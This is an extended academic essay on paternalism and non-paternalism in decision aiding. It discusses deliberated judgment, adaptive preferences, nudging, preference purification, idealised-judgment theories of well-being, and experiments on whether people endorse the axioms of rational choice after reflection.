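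Applying an objective list is also difficult in practice, because people who believe in one disagree about what is on it and even more about how to weigh its items. An analyst using such a list to advise the pianist would have to decide whether achievement ranks above length of life or below it. There may be a correct answer, but she cannot establish it in a way he would have to accept, whereas she can find out how he weighs the two himself.

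### When hearing the arguments doesn't help

Few people would deny the third premise, since it is only the claim that arguments *may* overturn a first answer. The more serious objection is that a client's judgment can remain defective even after he has heard every argument.

Deprivation is one source of trouble. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses preferences that adapt to what a person can get, like those of the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and to the position of women. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in rural India, in a village without a reliable supply of clean water, who apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently.

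This case supports the third premise, because the women changed their minds once they learned more. The argument is weaker when adaptation affects the standards by which someone weighs what she hears. Suppose a woman asks a careers adviser which of two badly paid jobs to take. Whenever the adviser mentions a training course, the woman replies that studying isn't for people like her. By her own standards, that reply defeats every argument for the course, so a model that recommends one of the two jobs could pass all of Cailloux and Meinard's checks.

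The adviser can still suggest that she thinks this way because nobody ever offered her a course, which is an argument about where her standard came from. He can also find a course with a grant and childcare and show her the application form, since preferences that adapted to a lack of options may change when her options change. If she still says no, Rawls rules out pushing her into it on the grounds that she will thank the adviser later. In the passage that Fernández Núñez quotes, Rawls says that the prospect of later consent does not justify "assaults on one's convictions and character".

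The adviser may also be wrong about her. A woman with three children and no savings can have excellent reasons for preferring a steady wage to two years of study, but to the adviser her preference looks the same as an adapted one. To tell them apart without relying on her own answers, he would need a theory of what she would want if she had never been poor, and that theory would be an outside standard. The objection still has force, because some clients will get advice that fits a judgment their circumstances have damaged, and non-paternalism accepts this.

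In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly argues for laws that force people to act in ways that serve their own ends, so her objection doesn't depend on a theory of what people ought to want. Most smokers, for instance, want a long and healthy life, but they misjudge the risks or assume they will be lucky, and decades of health warnings have not stopped all of them from smoking. Conly would therefore ban cigarettes. She requires such a law to serve people's long-term ends, be effective, do more good than harm and be the most efficient way to prevent the behaviour.

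In decision aiding, Conly's argument would apply to a client who hears the whole case for saving towards his pension, has no objection to it, and keeps spending because he is sure he will be rich by sixty. His decision is bad by his own standard, because he wants a comfortable old age. Conly would deny only that his judgment about how to achieve that goal deserves much respect.

Much of the evidence about such errors comes from people who choose without help, but a client has an analyst, who can show him how many people expect to be rich by sixty and how many are. If he then agrees that he was too optimistic, his deliberated judgment already includes the correction. He may still fail to act on that judgment and spend the money, so the analyst can suggest an automatic transfer on payday. This is compatible with non-paternalism because the client would be binding himself.

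Conly's objection still applies if the client understands the figures but remains convinced that he is the exception. His considered judgment then serves his own ends worse than someone else's decision would. A defender of non-paternalism can appeal to Feinberg, who holds that the client has the right to make this mistake, or can doubt that the other person would do better.

### Mill's doubt and the experiment in Cologne

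The fourth premise is that a standard gives the client no reason to change his mind if he has heard the case for it and rejected it. This is close to a truism. Applying the standard might still be good for him, but John Stuart Mill gave a reason to doubt this. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Other people must rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case. Mill concluded that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly. He did allow people to offer someone advice, even unwanted advice, as long as the person advised "is the final judge".

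Unlike Feinberg's argument, Mill's depends on facts about how well people choose for others. It seems weaker against an analyst who has spent weeks with a client than against a distant legislator, although even doctors can misjudge what their patients value.

In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) studied what people do when they can restrict someone else's options. In 2018, 303 participants in a laboratory in Cologne could each remove up to two of the three payment options available to a later participant. Every option combined a payment on the day with a payment six months later, and options that paid more on the day paid less in total. The table shows one menu, with removal rates averaged over the four menus in the main part of the experiment.

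| Option | Today | In six months | How often participants removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | 5.1% |
| Middle | €3 | €10 | 11.6% |
| Least patient | €5 | €1 | 32.7% |

Ambuehl and colleagues designed the experiment to exclude several other motives. The participants' own pay did not depend on what they removed. They could instead advise the other person by writing a message or marking an option with a red asterisk as a warning. The other person ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received the highest-ranked one that was left, so removing an option could not spare him temptation.

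Many participants removed options anyway. About 45% required some minimum of patience, while 38% never removed anything. Removals became more common as the impatient option became more expensive. In the rounds in which participants removed something, 65% said the smaller set was better for the other person, though about a quarter said it was worse. One participant's stated aim was to "protect him from himself".

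They apparently disapproved of impatience itself, rather than trying to correct the lapse economists usually have in mind, which is that people overvalue money they can have immediately. If they had been correcting that lapse, they should have intervened less when the experimenters postponed all the payments by a week, because no payment was then immediate, but they intervened at least as often.

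Their idea of what was good for the other person also matched their own tastes. Ambuehl and colleagues had measured each participant's patience in an online session several days earlier. Among those who removed options, the most patient allowed the other person about €1 less on the day than the least patient did. The largest possible difference was €5. Participants who never removed anything followed their own patience just as closely when they had to pick a single option for the other person. The two groups differed in their willingness to restrict someone, but hardly at all in how they judged what was good for that person.

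This is uncomfortable for analysts, because those who would never force a client can still give advice that reflects their own preferences. The laboratory advice favoured patience as well. Ambuehl and colleagues also cite research showing that professional advisers tend to steer clients towards the options the advisers choose for themselves.

The participants' beliefs were biased in the same direction. The least patient expected an unrestricted person to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient expected. As a result, 29.5% of the most patient quarter of those who removed options underestimated how many people their limits affected, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. On average, though, those who removed options overestimated this number. They expected their limits to change the choice of 9.5% of people, but the true figure was 5.6%.

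These results partly support Mill's suspicion that outsiders will interfere in the wrong place. The participants were deciding about small sums for strangers who had not asked for help, and the experiment can't show that the strangers would have been happier with a free choice. Participants also responded to what they learned about the other person, setting stricter limits for someone who called himself impatient and often regretted his decisions than for someone who was impatient and happy about it. So part of the problem was ignorance of what the other person thought, which an analyst can reduce by asking him.

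*Knowledge and Freedom* found that people also intervene far less when the chooser knows the odds. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, Grossmann (2026) tested whether time to think has a similar effect, using a representative sample of Americans. Each participant set a limit on how many of 25 boxes another person could open. Within that limit, the player could open as many boxes as he liked and earned $20 for each, but one box, chosen at random, wiped out all his earnings. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would open 12 or 13.

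Some players had to decide immediately, others had to wait a day, and others could revise their first decision the next day. The limits respondents set were practically the same in all three groups. The data were about twelve times as probable if time to think has no effect on the limits as if it has one. When respondents could also impose the wait themselves, those who did so set no looser limit. They did see some use in waiting, since they expected the average player to take less risk after a day and to come slightly closer to what they thought best.

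People seem to grant more freedom to someone who is informed than to someone who has only had time to think. However, a day's wait is a minimal form of deliberation. Nobody gave the players arguments and counter-arguments, and the people setting the limits never learned how a player had reasoned. The result therefore doesn't show how they would have treated a judgment that a player still held after hearing criticism of it.

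The experiments also help show where Conly's argument applies. Someone who corrects another person's means has to know that person's ends, and the participants in Cologne tended to assume that other people's ends were, or ought to be, like their own. This matters little with cigarettes, because nearly everyone wants to avoid lung cancer, but it matters a great deal when a pianist is weighing six months of life against his music. People are more likely to ask for help with decisions like the pianist's, so Conly could be right about many laws but wrong about most decision aiding.

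### Does non-paternalism break its own rule?

Cailloux and Meinard write that an analyst who uses their approach must accept rationality and non-paternalism as sound norms. Suppose a farmer asks for help deciding whether to sell his land. He believes that God will guide him to the right answer and that debating it shows a lack of faith. If the analyst insists on counter-arguments, she is using a criterion whose authority does not depend on his accepting it. Such a criterion is by definition an outside standard, so she seems to be breaking her own norm of non-paternalism.

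The analyst might reply that non-paternalism and rationality govern her work, not the farmer's decision. A surgeon washes her hands whatever the patient thinks of germs, and doing so doesn't rank his treatments. The comparison fits non-paternalism quite well, since that norm only tells the analyst what to keep out of the ranking. It fits rationality less well, because that requirement can change the result. The farmer might keep the land if he follows his first conviction but sell it if he has to answer objections.

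A better reply is that the client can examine the norms too, and decide with the analyst whether to adopt them, as Meinard and Cailloux propose. If the farmer agrees to hear objections, the requirement to hear them gets its authority from him, and he can withdraw his agreement later. But he and the analyst would presumably reach this decision by exchanging reasons, which is the practice he objects to. Meinard and Tsoukiàs's reflexive approach is circular in the same way, because the analyst and the client can question everything but have to defend their answers with arguments.

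Every other way of helping the farmer also relies on a norm. An analyst who writes down his first answer assumes that first answers count, and one who maximises his income assumes that income does. Cailloux and Meinard state openly that their framework has normative foundations, so they aren't inconsistent in relying on norms, though this doesn't show that their two norms are the right ones.

Disagreement about values can't show this either. If the analyst may not impose a view about income because people disagree about income, then for the same reason she may not impose the view that individuals should judge for themselves. A client might come from a family in which the eldest brother decides about land and nobody thinks individuals should. For such a client, the case for non-paternalism has to rest on Feinberg's right or on the fact that he came to her with a question of his own.

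The two norms do leave more open than an income standard does. A farmer who hears the objections can still conclude that he should follow his brother, or that he should pray and stop arguing, and the analyst can then base her advice on that conclusion. She can't do this for a farmer who refuses to hear any objection. She can work from his first conviction and tell him that she hasn't tested it, or explain how she works and let him look for someone else. If she is the only adviser he can reach, sending him away puts pressure on him to accept her norms, so she has more reason to help him on his terms.

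## Whether an idealised judgment is still the person's own

Suppose a farmer who has agreed to hear objections says he will keep his land, but the analyst tells him that his own judgment, once he has weighed the arguments, is to sell. He has never made that judgment, and Cailloux and Meinard chose the conditions under which he would make it. If other conditions would have led him to another judgment, then whoever chose the conditions has influenced the advice. His "deliberated judgment" may therefore be an outside standard presented as his own.

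Economists ran into the same problem when they tried to justify steering people's choices for their own good, and so did philosophers when they tried to define what is good for a person.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably steers people, without removing any option or changing its cost much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A university that enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out is nudging them.

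*From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging* (Barton and Grüne-Yanoff, 2015) distinguishes nudges by how they work. Some trigger a mental shortcut, such as going along with what other people do. Others, such as a compulsory cooling-off period before a purchase, block one. A third kind only informs, like a sign warning that a river is dangerous to swim in. An analyst who tells a client about a new study does much the same as the sign. If she saves the study for last with someone like Olivier, she is exploiting a shortcut.

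Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They think people's everyday choices are often bad, in the sense that people would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The judgment that counts for them is therefore a person's *latent preference*, which is what he would choose under those four conditions, and a good nudge steers him towards that choice. Like a deliberated judgment, a latent preference can belong to a person who has never expressed it.

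The economist Robert Sugden has shown how easily an outside standard can slip into an idealised judgment. His paper *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016) examines a passage in which Thaler and Sunstein move from the health risks of obesity to the conclusion that many Americans are not choosing the best diet for themselves. Thaler and Sunstein identify no error in anyone's reasoning. They take it as obvious that obesity is against a person's interests, and infer that overweight people must be reasoning badly. Their conclusion is supposedly about what these people want, but it rests entirely on a standard of health. A doctor could treat the pianist in the same way, by deciding that anyone who gives up six months of life for his music can't have thought it through.

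### Joe and the cake

Preference purification means working out what someone would prefer if he made no errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, test the idea on Thaler and Sunstein's famous cafeteria example. Joe chooses between cake and fruit, and takes whichever is at the front of the counter. The cafeteria's director wants to arrange the counter to suit what Joe really prefers.

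Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. By Thaler and Sunstein's criterion, Joe prefers whatever SuperReasoner takes. But SuperReasoner might still take whatever is at the front.

SuperReasoner knows how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he still has to weigh one against the other. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there is always a formula for this. If his reasoning doesn't settle the question, he feels the same pull as Joe towards the item at the front, and he can give in to it without breaking any principle of sound reasoning. His choices then vary with the layout just as Joe's do, so they can't help the director choose a layout. If a rational person had to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner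 would have to make up a ranking, and it is hard to see why a ranking made up by an imaginary person should count as Joe's.

Infante and colleagues conclude that many behavioural economists picture a person as an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that causes all the mistakes. They object that nobody has given a psychological account of how this agent reasons, or any reason to think its preferences would be consistent.

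They don't deny that people make mistakes. Some households pay more for energy than another supplier charges for exactly the same thing, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. Other inconsistencies are harder to resolve. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to double its value, but that doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

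The critique also applies to a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about risky treatments, but the answers are inconsistent. The proposal is to estimate how far the patient misjudges probabilities and overweights losses, then remove both effects so that the answers fit expected utility theory. Infante and colleagues do not object if the doctor is only tidying the data to fit a theory she finds useful, which they call "regularisation". They object to the claim that the patient had the tidied preferences all along. Expected utility theory is an outside standard unless the patient accepted it.

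Deliberated judgment withstands this critique fairly well. Its definition does not presuppose consistent preferences, since a client can have two incompatible judgments or none. If Joe hears every argument about cake and fruit and still chooses by the layout of the counter, the analyst has to report that the arguments don't settle the matter for him. She learns this from Joe himself, not from a model of a more rational Joe. However, an analyst who assumes without evidence that a client's own standards settle every question is still assuming an inner rational agent.

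Defenders of purification have tried to do without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which is about how people reason, from structural rationality, which is about whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural view, an economist can look for preferences that fit together without supposing that something inside Joe has reasoned its way to them. But a student could consistently value the mug at $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between, so requiring consistency doesn't identify her preference. She may also not mind being inconsistent about a mug, and consistency has no authority over her unless she accepts it. An analyst who imposes it anyway is again applying an outside standard.

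### Sugden and Sunstein on Thomas's operation

"As judged by themselves" can also refer more simply to what people already want. Thaler once noticed his dinner guests filling up on cashews before the meal and took the bowl into the kitchen. They thanked him. They already wanted to stop, so he didn't need to work out what they would have wanted under ideal conditions.

Sugden accepts that such cases exist but doubts that they are common. He imagines asking Jane, an overweight cafeteria customer who knows what dieticians recommend, why she takes the cake. She might say that she can't resist it, but she might also say that she doesn't care to live to a great age, that her grandparents were fat and lived long, or that experts keep changing their advice. An observer may think some of these answers are mistaken, but Jane does not, so a nudge towards the fruit goes against her current judgment.

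Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied that many people do have clear goals and only need help reaching them. His example is Luke, who forgets his heart medicine and is glad when his doctor texts him. Sunstein calls this kind of help, which a satnav also gives, paternalism about means. He also asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue with self-control, and 70 percent said yes.

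Sugden (2017) replied, in a paper with the same title, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, that if every expert people hire is a paternalist, the word no longer means much. He also thought the survey set the bar too low, since it asked about any issue, large or small, in any part of life. Its opening words, "Many people believe", were a nudge. He preferred to look at how many people use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting company with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a "panic button" to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts each week. That is only one user in 900 a week, but the total could be considerably higher over a year, and some gamblers who know they have a problem may never press the button.

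The most important case for decision aiding is Sunstein's example of Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. He will follow his doctor's advice and be equally satisfied whether she recommends the operation, stressing what he could lose without it, or advises against it, stressing what he could lose by having it. Both outcomes therefore meet Sunstein's criterion that Thomas be better off as judged by himself. Sunstein concedes that the criterion can't decide between them, and that someone would have to examine Thomas's welfare directly or find out what informed people choose. He still finds it useful because it excludes outcomes that people would dislike.

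Sugden replies that Thomas may not stay satisfied. Shortly before the operation, he might look at a website that stresses the risks and wish he had said no. Thomas's judgment depends on how someone presents the operation, so nobody can use it to decide how to present the operation.

A doctor who follows Cailloux and Meinard can avoid this problem by giving Thomas both presentations and asking him whether either argument defeats the other. If he reaches a view and keeps it when she reverses the order, her choice of words probably didn't determine it. If he changes sides each time, as Olivier did with the two studies, she has found no deliberated judgment and should tell him so. He still has to decide about the operation, and knowing that his answer has been following her emphasis may well help him.

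### Doing without a corrected preference

Some economists have tried to respect people's choices without asking what they would prefer if they made no errors. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect the choice but that an adviser treats as irrelevant to which option is better. In the cafeteria, the layout of the counter is an ancillary condition. Joe *unambiguously* chooses one item over another if, whatever the layout, he never takes the second when the first is available.

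Suppose the counter also has a stale sandwich, which Joe never takes if he can have cake or fruit. He then unambiguously chooses both cake and fruit over the sandwich, but neither over the other. Bernheim and Rangel's advice is "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

Bernheim and Rangel prove that such comparisons never run in a circle. Suppose Joe never took fruit when there was cake, never took the sandwich when there was fruit, and never took cake when there was the sandwich. Faced with all three, he could not take any of them. Since they assume that people always choose something, the circle is impossible.

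This method never overrules a choice that a person makes consistently, but it often gives no answer. To get more answers, an economist can leave out choices made under suspect conditions, such as when the person couldn't take in the information. Someone then has to decide which conditions are suspect, which they can't do from the choices alone. Bernheim and Rangel describe a person who chooses one thing in advance and another when the time comes. Some people would trust the advance choice because temptation had not yet distorted it, while others would trust the later one because people fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them.

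An analyst who sets aside a client's shallow preferences is also deciding which choices count. This is easier to defend because the analyst goes back to the client, who can say whether he accepts the argument that is supposed to have changed his mind.

Sugden would stop ranking the options. Under his *opportunity criterion*, a person is better off when he has more options to choose from, however inconsistently he chooses. Infante and colleagues argue that this makes sense if public officials are working for citizens, who may know that their choices vary with the context and still want officials to respect those choices. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden maintains that opportunity comes before welfare in this kind of theory.

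By this criterion, the cafeteria should offer both cake and fruit, but the director still has to put one of them at the front. Similarly, if the analyst adds leeks to the gardener's list, the gardener has more opportunity, but he asked which vegetable to grow, and the criterion can't rank carrots above lettuce. The criterion gives an analyst a good reason not to hide options, but it can't support a recommendation.

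Fumagalli objects that opportunities are no more reliable or informative than preferences as a foundation for welfare economics. *A neglected topos in behavioural normative economics* accepts much of Sugden's critique of purification but adds that people also care about how they come to choose, because they value a sense of agency. Christian Schubert objects that people may want to restrict their future options to develop as persons. Sugden, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, replies that such wishes are less common than Schubert thinks. But they do occur in decision aiding, for example when a client who knows he will spend his pension savings asks for help putting them out of reach.

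### Railton's fully informed adviser

Philosophers have long discussed the idea that what is good for a person depends on what he would want if he knew enough. Peter Railton gave the best-known version in *Moral Realism* (1986). He describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard for him to digest. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's view clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

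Railton asks what the informed man would want for his uninformed self, not for himself. The distinction matters because Lonnie-Plus, the version of Lonnie who knows everything, has no use for a doctor but can still want Lonnie to see one. Railton also holds that a person's good must be something he would find attractive, at least if he were rational and aware, since otherwise it would be alien to him.

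David Velleman objected in 1988 to a similar theory by Richard Brandt, which tests desires by having people picture the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. Velleman argued that the same facts can be represented in many ways, with different effects on what people want. For example, the pianist could learn about numb fingers from a percentage, a photograph or a conversation with a violinist who can no longer play. All three may be accurate, and none is obviously the one a fully informed person should have in mind, so his "informed" desire depends on who chose the representation.

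Velleman's objection doesn't defeat Cailloux and Meinard's definition. They don't need a single correct way of presenting the facts, because a decisive argument has to withstand every wording of an objection to it. But Velleman's point remains a serious problem in practice, because an analyst presents only a few wordings to a real client. She may judge an objection weak because she put it as a percentage, when mentioning the violinist would have changed the pianist's mind.

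In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel questioned whether anyone could be fully informed in the way that full information theories require. To compare two lives properly, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside. If he lived one and then the other, his memory of the first would colour the second. He could not, for example, experience a sheltered life as it is for someone who doesn't know about the alternatives. If he forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all his memories at the end, it is unclear why his verdict should be fair to every life he had led. Sobel also feared that a person's fully informed self might see his ordinary life much as people see life with severe brain damage, and wish his ordinary self dead.

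Cailloux and Meinard ask for much less. Their client has to react to arguments, not live through every alternative, and he judges from his own position rather than from outside it. But he may know all the arguments and still be wrong about what an option would be like. The doctor could reduce this risk a little, for example by asking the pianist to play in thick gloves for an afternoon. However, he can take the gloves off afterwards, and the first month of treatment may still change a judgment that no argument could.

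Connie Rosati asked in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) why anyone should defer to his fully informed self. Learning changes people. Suppose that months of reading about illness and death turned the pianist into a man who cared little about music and wanted every extra week he could get. That man would be better informed and would recommend treatment A, but the pianist could reasonably say that this man is someone else, with different concerns.

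The formal definition contains a partial answer, though Cailloux and Meinard don't present it as one. The perspectives in which a decisive argument has to hold include the client's present one. If the pianist currently thinks that losing his music defeats the argument from six extra months, that argument isn't decisive, whatever he would think if he no longer cared about music. A longer argument for A could be decisive only if the pianist, as he is now, also had no objection that defeats it. The drawback is that the more someone could change, the fewer arguments are likely to be decisive for him, and there may be none for a young client choosing a career.

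### Enoch's question

The objections of Velleman, Sobel and Rosati concern how to idealise a person's attitudes. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why we should idealise them at all. Checking the time on a working watch makes sense because there is a correct time and a working watch is more likely to show it. Idealising a person's judgment would make sense for the same reason if there were a correct answer that he would be more likely to find under better conditions. But many philosophers who idealise believe that nothing is good for a person independently of his attitudes, so for them there is no independent correct answer to find. If only attitudes matter, Enoch asks, why not use the ones the person actually has?

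Sobel replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that people want things because of what they believe those things are like. Lonnie wants milk because he thinks it will settle his stomach. Correcting him serves a desire he already has, and requires no independent truth about what is good for him. This is convincing for facts, but it does less to explain why a client should also hear objections to his priorities, such as an argument that six months of life are worth more than a career.

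In decision aiding, the client's request is a better answer. Cailloux and Meinard are trying to define what advice should rest on, not what is good for the client. If he asked for help in making up his mind, that request is the reason to idealise, without any need for a theory of value. But Enoch's question still needs an answer when the client doesn't want to deliberate. The gardener in a hurry can ask why the judgment he would reach by deliberating has more authority than the one he holds now, and "you would hold it if you listened longer" is a weak answer.

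### The arguments that nobody has found

Someone still has to choose which arguments the client hears, and in what order. No defence of deliberated judgment removes this problem, because a client can confirm that one argument defeats another but can't react to one that the analyst left out. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff report the philosopher Luc Bovens's condition that people must be able to see each particular nudge to be able to avoid it, not just know that nudges exist. Similarly, rather than only mention that the order of arguments can matter, a doctor should tell the pianist that she has put the survival figures last and offer to go through everything again in reverse order.

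She could also ask a colleague who favours the other treatment to supply the objections. This would make it harder for her to choose only objections she can answer. Some selection would remain, since two cancer specialists may both overlook an objection that a hand therapist would have raised.

The idealistic reading of the definition, which includes undiscovered arguments, makes the problem worse. Suppose that in twenty years researchers find that the numbness from treatment A usually fades within weeks. On this reading, that finding already helps determine the pianist's deliberated judgment, although neither he nor his doctor can know it. He can't recognise the judgment as his own or check a claim about it. Anyone could then tell him that he "really" wants A, and answer each denial by saying he hasn't heard all the arguments. Sugden's complaint about obesity and Rosati's about the informed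 self both apply fully here.

The pragmatic reading avoids this, but the doctor should still claim only what she has tested, which is that the pianist heard about these trials and these objections in March and still preferred B. If a trial in June shows that the numbness fades, he can reconsider.

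## Whether people accept the axioms of rational choice on reflection

A doctor can test what one patient still prefers after hearing an argument. Economists and psychologists have run similar tests on larger groups, mostly using choices between lotteries instead of treatments. Participants heard arguments about the axioms of rational choice, which imply expected utility theory.

Whether people accept the axioms on reflection matters to every analyst who uses rational choice theory. An analyst who corrects clients' choices to fit the theory is imposing it on them if they understand the axioms and still reject them, but not if they accept the axioms once someone has explained them.

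### What the independence axiom demands

Independence is the most disputed of the axioms. Suppose someone prefers one lottery to another. Independence requires him to keep that preference when an experimenter mixes both lotteries, in the same proportion, with any third one. The French economist Maurice Allais became famous for pairs of choices in which many people do otherwise. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) uses a simple pair of this kind, in which the prizes are sums of money:

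| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000, otherwise nothing |
| Second choice | 25% chance of 3,000, otherwise nothing | 20% chance of 4,000, otherwise nothing |

People typically prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Each preference seems sensible on its own, but together they violate independence, because the second choice is equivalent to the first preceded by a draw. In the draw, a person has a 75% chance of going home with nothing and a 25% chance of facing the first choice. Planning to take the safe 3,000 therefore gives them a 25% chance of getting it, while planning to gamble gives them a 20% chance of 4,000 (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2). Their plan matters only if they get past the draw, and they then face exactly the first choice, so they seem to have no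 reason to choose differently.

The same conflict appears in the arithmetic of expected utility. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning 4,000 has a utility of 1, and winning 3,000 has a utility of *u*. Preferring a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 implies that *u* is above 0.8. Preferring a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000 implies that 0.2 is more than 0.25 × *u*, which puts *u* below 0.8, so no value of *u* fits both choices.

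The amounts could also be days of life. A patient would first choose between about eight more years for certain and an 80% chance of about eleven. If he took the eight years, a doctor who used expected utility would infer that his *u* is above 0.8. In the second choice, she would therefore recommend the 25% chance of eight years, although he prefers the 20% chance of eleven.

He may have a reason for his preference. If he gambles and loses in the first choice, he has given up something he could have had for certain. In the second choice neither option was certain, so he has less to regret. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* shows that the usual choices no longer violate independence if the description of each outcome includes what the person would have received from the other option. Getting nothing after refusing a certain 3,000 is then a different outcome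 from just getting nothing. But an analyst can then no longer tell from the amounts alone whether a client has violated the axiom, so she has to ask him what else matters to him about the outcomes.

### Gilboa's test of irrationality

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave expected utility theory one of its best-known axiomatic foundations. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount that he contradicted his own theory when he first faced Allais's choices, and then convinced himself that he had made an error. Allais thought that a rational person could stand by such choices. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, stresses that Allais presented them as an argument about "the rational man", not "the real man".

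In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed settling such disagreements one person at a time. A choice is irrational for someone if he would want to change it after somebody has analysed it for him. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues explain in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) that people who revise their choices after learning how they broke an axiom regard those choices as irrational, while people who persist regard them as rational. By this test, Savage's first choices were irrational because he wanted to change them, but someone who hears the same explanation and keeps his choices is not irrational.

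Testing whether people accept the axioms on reflection fits non-paternalism well, but someone may keep violating an axiom because he didn't follow the explanation, or give in because an expert seemed to expect it. The result can also depend on who explains the problem, since Savage would explain the lottery draw and Allais would explain why certainty is worth paying for.

Kenneth MacCrimmon had tried something similar in 1968. He gave people problems that were likely to make them violate several axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) write in *Reconsidering mistakes* that this early work suggested people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. They also point out that these experiments used small samples, paid participants little or nothing, and often let the experimenter guide the discussion.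 Participants who know less about the theory than the experimenter may agree mainly to end the discussion.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. Their 29 participants made choices like Allais's, read an argument for the other way of choosing, and chose again. Most kept their original choices, and violations of Savage's axiom remained common. This counts against Savage's view that people would accept the axiom on reflection, but the choices were hypothetical and the sample was small.

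Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 with 147 people in Germany, who received real money. Participants faced two choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, each with tickets numbered 1 to 100. In each choice, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same in both lotteries, so under Savage's rule participants should ignore them and compare only the first 25. At the start, 60 people broke this rule, about half in Allais's direction and half in the opposite one. Those 60 then read an argument for Savage's position, and the other 87 read one for Allais's.

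Both arguments were persuasive. Of the 60 people who had broken the rule, 32 switched to following it, while 31 of the 87 who had followed it switched to Allais's pattern. Afterwards 61 people broke the rule, one more than before, but now 50 of them broke it in Allais's direction and only 11 in the other, for which nobody had offered an argument. Bayle and colleagues report that Humphrey and Kruse extended these findings in a second study in 2025.

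The explanation therefore doesn't lead everyone to accept the axiom, and we can't conclude that the 50 had rejected it for good. Each participant read only the argument against his own first choices, without a reply to it. Some of those who switched might have switched back after hearing a reply, as Olivier did with the studies on the flipped classroom.

### Approving of a rule and then breaking it

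In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people about the axioms before having them choose between lotteries. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw six axioms in which coloured circles stood for lotteries they hadn't seen. For each axiom, they could have the rule determine a later choice or make that choice themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C instead of A", to test whether people would accept any rule they were given.

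Participants selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. For the independence axiom, the figures were 83% and 14%. This shows that people understood enough to avoid absurd rules, but they may not have wanted to follow the real ones without exception. Someone who thought a rule was usually right might also hand over the choice to save effort.

They then made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to produce violations. Approving of an axiom did not help people follow it. Those who had selected an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of those who had selected independence, 75% broke it at least once.

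In the last part, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. The table shows what they did. (The remaining cases were mostly people who changed their choices but still broke the rule.)

| Axiom | What it requires | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
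|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Always choose the same way between the same two lotteries | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Don't switch when a part that both lotteries share changes | 55% | 0% | 41% |
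| Independence | Don't switch when both are mixed with the same third lottery | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | Pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Across all six axioms, when participants' choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected as a rule, they changed their choices in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%. With the opposite rules, they were more likely to drop the rule (35%) than to change their choices (20%). Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding what the axiom implies. They conclude that violations are often, but not always, mistakes.

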